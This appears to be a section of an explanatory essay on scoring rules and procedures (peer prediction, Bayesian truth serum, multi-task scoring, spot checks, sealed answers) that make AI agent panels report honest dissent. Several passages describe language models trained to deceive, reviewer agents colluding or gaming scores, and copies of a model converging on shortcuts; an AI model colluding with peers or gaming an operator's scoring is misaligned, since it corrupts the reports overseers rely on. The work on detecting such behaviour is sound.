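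Whether an agent should follow a unanimous group depends on how reliable that group is. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers were split, the models corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers and abandoned 15.6% of their right ones. Unanimously right peers raised the correction rate to 51.5%, while unanimously wrong peers raised the rate of abandoning right answers to 62.9%. Part of this gap may arise because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. The models also differed greatly. Wrong peers misled Qwen2.5-7B 95.5% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 18.4% of the time.

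Suppose a model is right 70% of the time alone, its errors are unrelated to its peers', and unanimous peers help only when they are right and mislead only when they are wrong. At the average rates of helping and misleading found by Qu and colleagues, listening to a unanimous group raises the model's accuracy if the group is right more than about 74% of the time. The three independent reviewers in the earlier code-review example, whose unanimous verdicts are right 92.7% of the time, would raise its accuracy by about 11 percentage points, while the copiers, who are right only 70% of the time, would lower it by about 2.

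Conforming helps an agent most when its peers have not conformed, and it mainly helps agents that must act on their own answers. An operator who wants the majority's answer can simply count independent votes. Asking the agents to follow one another first makes that count less informative.

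## Scoring rules and procedures that make dissent worth reporting

An operator who wants independent answers has to reward agents for giving them. Without an answer key, the operator can only compare agents with one another, but the comparison doesn't have to reward matching answers. *Peer prediction* scores a report by how much it helps to predict other agents' reports, so it can reward an agent for a finding that most of its peers will miss.

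### Predicting a peer instead of matching one

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed the method for settings such as online reviews. Suppose an eBay buyer has a bad experience with a seller who has an excellent record. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so a buyer rewarded for agreement would keep quiet. Miller and colleagues compare this problem to herding. They propose that the operator use the buyer's report to forecast what another buyer will report, then reward the first buyer according to how accurate the forecast is. The operator does the calculation, so the buyer only has to report what happened.

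In the earlier code-review example, 10% of changes are flawed, and each reviewer sees 30% of real flaws and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound changes. A reviewer therefore reports a flaw in 3.9% of changes, which is the operator's starting forecast for any peer. The forecast rises to 23.3% if the first reviewer reports a flaw and falls to 3.1% if the first reviewer stays silent. The score is ln(new/old), where old and new are the probabilities that the starting and updated forecasts gave to what the peer did.

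Reporting a flaw earns ln(0.233/0.039) = 1.79 if the peer also reports one and ln(0.767/0.961) = −0.23 if the peer doesn't. A reviewer who has seen a flaw therefore expects 0.233 × 1.79 − 0.767 × 0.23, or about 0.24, from reporting it and about −0.05 from silence. On the same evidence, an agreement score favored silence by 0.77 to 0.23. The reviewer still expects the peer to say nothing, but a match on a flaw now adds much more to the score than a mismatch subtracts. A reviewer who has seen no flaw expects −0.16 from falsely reporting one and slightly more than zero from silence, so the score doesn't reward disagreement for its own sake.

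The logarithm makes this a *proper* scoring rule, which means forecasters expect the highest score only if they give their true probabilities. An honest report leads the operator to the forecast the reviewer would have made. This works if the peer is also honest and everyone, including the operator, accepts the same base rate and error rates.

The incentive to read the code is weak. An honest reviewer earns about 0.010 points per change on average, and one that accepts everything unread loses about 0.001. If reading a change costs 10 cents, each point must be worth about $9 for reading to be worthwhile. Miller and colleagues show that the operator can scale up all the scores like this without changing which report is best.

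Peer prediction can also penalize the reviewer with the most unusual evidence. Suppose one reviewer has a log file that its peers lack and finds a flaw in it, and the peers flag such changes only 1% of the time. If the operator treats the report like any other and forecasts a 23.3% chance that a peer flags the change, the reviewer expects −0.21 from reporting the flaw and 0.01 from silence. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters report anything else they know that affects the forecast. If the reviewer can add that the flaw is visible only in the log, the operator can forecast 1%, and the reviewer again expects slightly more from reporting honestly (0.016) than from silence (0.006).

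### Answers that are surprisingly common

An operator may not know how often reviewers miss flaws. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a scoring rule for surveys, the Bayesian Truth Serum, that doesn't require this knowledge. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, even if only a minority gives it.

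A respondent who gives answer k receives a score of ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + αΣ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ), where x̄ is the actual share of respondents giving an answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, y is the respondent's own prediction, and α is a positive weight. The second term rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum of zero when they are exactly right.

In a large group of honest code reviewers, those who see a flaw predict that 23.3% of the others will report one, and those who see nothing predict 3.1%. If there is a flaw, 30% report it, but the geometric mean of the predictions is 5.7%, so reporting earns ln(0.30/0.057) = 1.66 from the first part of the score. If there is no flaw, 1% report one, the geometric mean is 3.2%, and reporting earns −1.16. A reviewer who has seen a flaw is 77% sure that it is real, so it expects to earn 1.01 by reporting it and −0.19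 by staying silent.

The method assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs, although the operator needn't know them. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that the original guarantee also requires an infinite number of respondents. Later variants work with as few as three.

Weaver and Prelec (2016) tested the Bayesian truth serum by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalized claims to recognize these items, so truthful answers scored higher.

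*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the formula as a training reward. The respondents are several samples from one model. Each gives an answer and predicts, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many samples will answer "1." If every sample gives the same wrong answer and predicts that the others will too, each scores zero, whereas a majority reward would give each the full reward. But giving every sample zero doesn't push the model toward the right answer, so the serum cannot correct an error that all the samples share and expect.

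### When everyone reports the same thing

Honesty is the best response to honest peers, but reviewers can also settle on uninformative reports. Under the first scoring rule above, if every reviewer reports a flaw in every change, each scores 1.79 per change, about 170 times the honest average, and no reviewer gains by being the only one to stop. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that the original method has equilibria with higher scores than truth-telling.

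Miller and colleagues suggest charging each rater an amount equal to another rater's score, so that the group can't profit from colluding. The operator can also wait until the reports are in and then pick each rater's peer at random. These measures remove the extra profit from colluding, but raters that report the same thing every time still avoid the work of reading.

Comparing reports across several tasks can remove the reward for always giving the same report. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) builds on a method by Dasgupta and Ghosh that needs only two agents and three tasks. An agent earns 1 point if it agrees with a peer on a shared "bonus" task, and loses 1 point if its report on a second task matches the peer's report on a third. Two reviewers that always report a flaw therefore each score zero. The agents don't know which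 task is the bonus, so they have to treat all of them alike.

The table compares what a code reviewer expects from each score when its peers are honest. The last column assumes that a report is equally likely to count toward the bonus or the penalty.

| Saw | Reports | Agreement with one peer | Peer prediction | Bayesian Truth Serum, large group | Bonus and penalty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
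| A flaw | A flaw | 0.23 | 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| A flaw | Nothing | 0.77 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| Nothing | A flaw | 0.03 | −0.16 | −0.95 | −0.004 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

When there are more than two possible answers, rewarding only exact agreement can be a mistake. If one reviewer considers a flaw severe, a peer may be more likely than usual to call it moderate. Shnayder and colleagues therefore count two reports as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The operator has to know which pairs of reports do so, or estimate this from many tasks. The tasks must also be statistically alike, which is doubtful if a panel reviews both spelling corrections and changes to a login system.

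*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related score for language models that judge another model's answers. The tasks are split into two sets, and each judge is compared with a peer on both. For each set, the method multiplies the number of answers both judges accept by the number both reject. It then subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement, where only the first judge accepts and where only the second does. The judge's final score is the product of the results for the two sets. A judge that gives the same verdict every time gets zero. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) shows that this kind of score makes honesty the best strategy whatever the peers do.

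The proof works with two judges and four tasks, but that is hardly enough in practice, because with the code-review numbers only about one in 2,850 four-task batches would produce a nonzero payment. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods. But they still reward the answer-writing model for matching the judges' majority, so it can learn any mistake that most of the judges share.

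Gao and colleagues prove that no scoring method based only on reports can guarantee that honesty earns the highest score, unless the operator already knows how the signals are distributed. Students who grade each other's essays, for example, could agree on grades by looking only at length. Code reviewers could likewise flag exactly those changes that are unusually long. If 5% of changes are, and the operator learns its forecasts from past reports and scores with the logarithmic rule, these reviewers would earn about 0.20 per change, compared with 0.01 for honest ones. Copies of one model might even settle on such a shortcut without communicating, because they respond to the same features.

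Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks instead of peer prediction. The operator compares a random sample of reports with a trusted evaluation and pays a flat amount for the rest. Each agent's pay doesn't depend on its peers, so it gains nothing from collusion. They prove that adding peer prediction to the checks increases the number of checks needed, for every applicable method they knew of.

Enough of the checked changes must be flawed to make reading worthwhile for the reviewer. In the code-review example, an honest reviewer is right 92.1% of the time, and one that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. If reading a change costs 10 cents and the operator checks 5% of changes, a correct verdict on a checked change must be worth at least $95 to justify reading. If the operator plants bugs so that half of the checked changes are flawed, about $14 is enough.

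### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to answers of several hundred words. One model is the source, another is the target, and a third, the expert, predicts the target's answer. The source's score is log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer), using probabilities assigned by the expert. The expert first receives three earlier questions with both models' answers. It doesn't have to judge whether any answer is correct.

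An informed source should help the expert more because it can often predict others' mistakes. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium yields a higher payoff. If the priors differ, honesty remains approximately optimal when there are enough participants and experts from the same population. Neither proof covers collusion.

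For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and discarded the answer key. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers to make it less truthful, then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one-sixtieth as many parameters as the Llama model. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

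Qiu and colleagues also compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, ordinary grading by a language model was worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. They explain that a weak expert has to rely on the source because it can't solve the problem alone, so a false answer damages its prediction more than it would damage that of a strong expert, which already has a good idea of what the target will say.

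The advantage of weak experts isn't consistent, though. A 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B above the deceptive one on 78.5% of questions, compared with 76.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter expert and 44.3% for a 3-billion-parameter one. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness. An operator who chose the strongest expert could therefore reward wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on a few questions with known answers.

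The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Code review is probably more like mathematics than the other two, but Qiu and colleagues did not test it.

Honest answers resemble one another, so the score might only reward similarity to an honest majority. To test this, Qiu and colleagues used models from different families, and groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Weak experts still did well. They also did well against a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

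With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With the 360-million-parameter expert, a participant generally did better by switching from deception to honesty, even when the other three were deceptive.

All participants saw the same questions, and the dishonest ones gave false answers instead of withholding evidence. The experiments show that peer prediction can penalize lies, which makes it promising for this problem, but none tests whether it would lead an agent to report a finding that no other agent has.

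### When peers share a mistake

Suppose reviewers built on similar models all react to the same harmless pattern in the code. If one reviewer realizes the alarm is false but knows its peers will raise it, its expected peer-prediction score is 1.79 if it joins them and −0.23 if it stays silent, because a shared error predicts other reports as well as a fact does.

The best judges may be especially prone to making the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each of which judged 91% to 93% of pairs of responses correctly. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. But the errors of strong and weak judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small open models to six leading ones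 raised the panel's effective size from 1.88 independent judges to 3.83.

Mixing judges this way makes their agreement more informative, but doesn't necessarily produce the best verdict. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) gives another reason to choose peers carefully. For Qwen2.5-7B, agreement with two large models from other families predicted correctness better than agreement among 100 of its own samples. A typical pair of peers was not significantly better than the samples, and for one of the other models tested, even the larger peers didn't help. An operator can't find errors that the whole panel shares by comparing its members' answers, so some trusted answers are needed here too.

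### Sealed answers and speaking order

A simpler precaution is to collect every answer before showing any of them. This stops agents from copying each other, whether out of trust in their peers or to look competent. They can still guess which answer will be popular and give that one, and they can still make the same errors.

When agents don't trust whoever collects the answers, they can use a commit-reveal procedure. Each agent first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its answer combined with a secret random number. Once all the fingerprints are public, the agents reveal their answers and numbers, and anyone can check them against the fingerprints. Without the random number, a copier facing a yes-or-no question could compute the fingerprints of "yes" and "no" and see which one a peer had published. An operator running its own panel can get the same protection by keeping the answers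 to itself.

Sealing reports prevents later agents from building on what earlier ones found. Miller and colleagues describe a compromise in which raters report in small groups. The operator scores each rater against another in the same group and reveals the group's reports only after every member has reported. Later groups can then use them.

Reports in such a sequence should describe evidence rather than verdicts. In the earlier example with Ann, Bob and Carol, whose signals are right 70% of the time, suppose Ann and Bob report favorable evidence and Carol sees signs of a flaw. The change is still 70% likely to be sound, so Carol should vote to accept it. But if the operator uses her report to forecast the next reviewer's evidence and scores her on that forecast, she scores higher on average by reporting the signs of a flaw. She can then vote with the majority without hiding what she saw,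 which removes the loss caused by statistical herding.

Letting the least able or least senior agents speak first helps somewhat. Suppose four reviewers are right 70% of the time and a fifth is right 80% of the time, with independent signals and an even prior. If the best reviewer speaks first, the others follow, and the group is right 80% of the time. If the best reviewer speaks last, and reviewers with no preference report honestly, the group is right about 84% of the time. Sealed answers, weighted by ability, raise this to 86%. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes a similar result by Ottaviani and Sørensen, who found that changing the order of speakers in a committee recovers only some of the lost information.

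The best procedure depends on what the agents want. Valsecchi's survey also covers a 1993 model by David Austen-Smith in which two experts want to influence the decision itself, and sequential reports reveal more than simultaneous ones. In a 2007 model by Bauke Visser and Otto Swank, experts who care about their reputations talk privately before they vote, then publicly appear to agree. An operator who seals the first answers should therefore keep them on record, because a final vote may hide the disagreement.

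### Paying for results and contributions

Scoring agents on later outcomes, such as whether the code failed, removes the direct reward for matching their peers. Agents can still share blame for a mistake, as managers do in Scharfstein and Stein's model, where the market also learns the outcome. An operator can avoid this by scoring each agent on its own record, regardless of whether its peers made the same mistake.

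Data on outcomes is often incomplete. If a reviewer blocks a change, nobody may ever learn whether it was sound. Miller and colleagues give the example of an admissions committee member who can always make the outcome agree with a negative rating by vetoing the applicant.

Rewarding marginal contribution targets copying more directly. In a design by the economist Robin Hanson, agents revise a shared forecast in turn, and each is rewarded for how much it improved the forecast once the outcome is known. If two honest reviewers have seen no flaw in a change, the chance that it is flawed is 5.3%. A third reviewer that sees a flaw should raise the forecast to 62.5%. It gains ln(0.625/0.053) = 2.47 if the flaw is real and loses 0.93 if it isn't, for an expected gain of 1.20, compared with zero if it leaves the forecast unchanged.

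The operator can also pay reviewers according to how their reports affect the decision. If shipping the flaw would cost $1,000 and blocking a sound change would cost $50, acting on the third reviewer's report saves $606 on average. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines a payment of this kind with a score for accuracy and occasional audits. In its setting, an operator uses language-model agents' reports of relevance to allocate a limited number of places.

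These payments work only if one report can change the decision. Under majority rule, a lone rejection against two acceptances has no effect and earns nothing, however good its evidence. If two reviewers independently find the same flaw, removing either report leaves the decision unchanged, so neither gets paid. The operator could instead average each reviewer's contribution over every possible order of reporting, which would split the payment between the two reviewers.

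### Private channels and requests for dissent

A confidential channel removes the pressure to agree with peers, but an agent still has a reason to protect its reputation with the evaluator unless the channel also hides its identity from the evaluator. Hiding identities makes it harder to reward agents individually, although a separate program could calculate the rewards without revealing who wrote each report. The operator should still share the evidence with the group so that other agents can use it.

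Telling agents to voice disagreement is easy, and it reduced conformity in the team experiments by Mansuri and colleagues. It counteracts a habit of deferring or a prompt that makes agreement sound desirable. But if the operator keeps rewarding agreement, an agent that responds to the score still has a reason to conform.

### Dissent without evidence

Rewarding disagreement can lead agents to feign dissent instead of agreement, as happens in forecasting contests with a single prize. Valsecchi describes a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which experts who know their own ability want to appear talented. At first they exaggerate what new information implies, because able experts have more reason to change their views. Later they change their views too little, because a large revision would suggest they were wrong before.

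Suppose an operator pays a code reviewer 1 for a correct verdict and adds a bonus whenever the reviewer disagrees with a peer. A reviewer that has seen no flaw estimates a 7% chance that one exists. If the bonus is larger than 0.91, the reviewer maximizes its expected payment by reporting a flaw, because the peer will almost certainly report none. If the operator pays the bonus only when the dissenting verdict is correct, the reviewer gains from inventing a flaw only when the bonus exceeds about 20.
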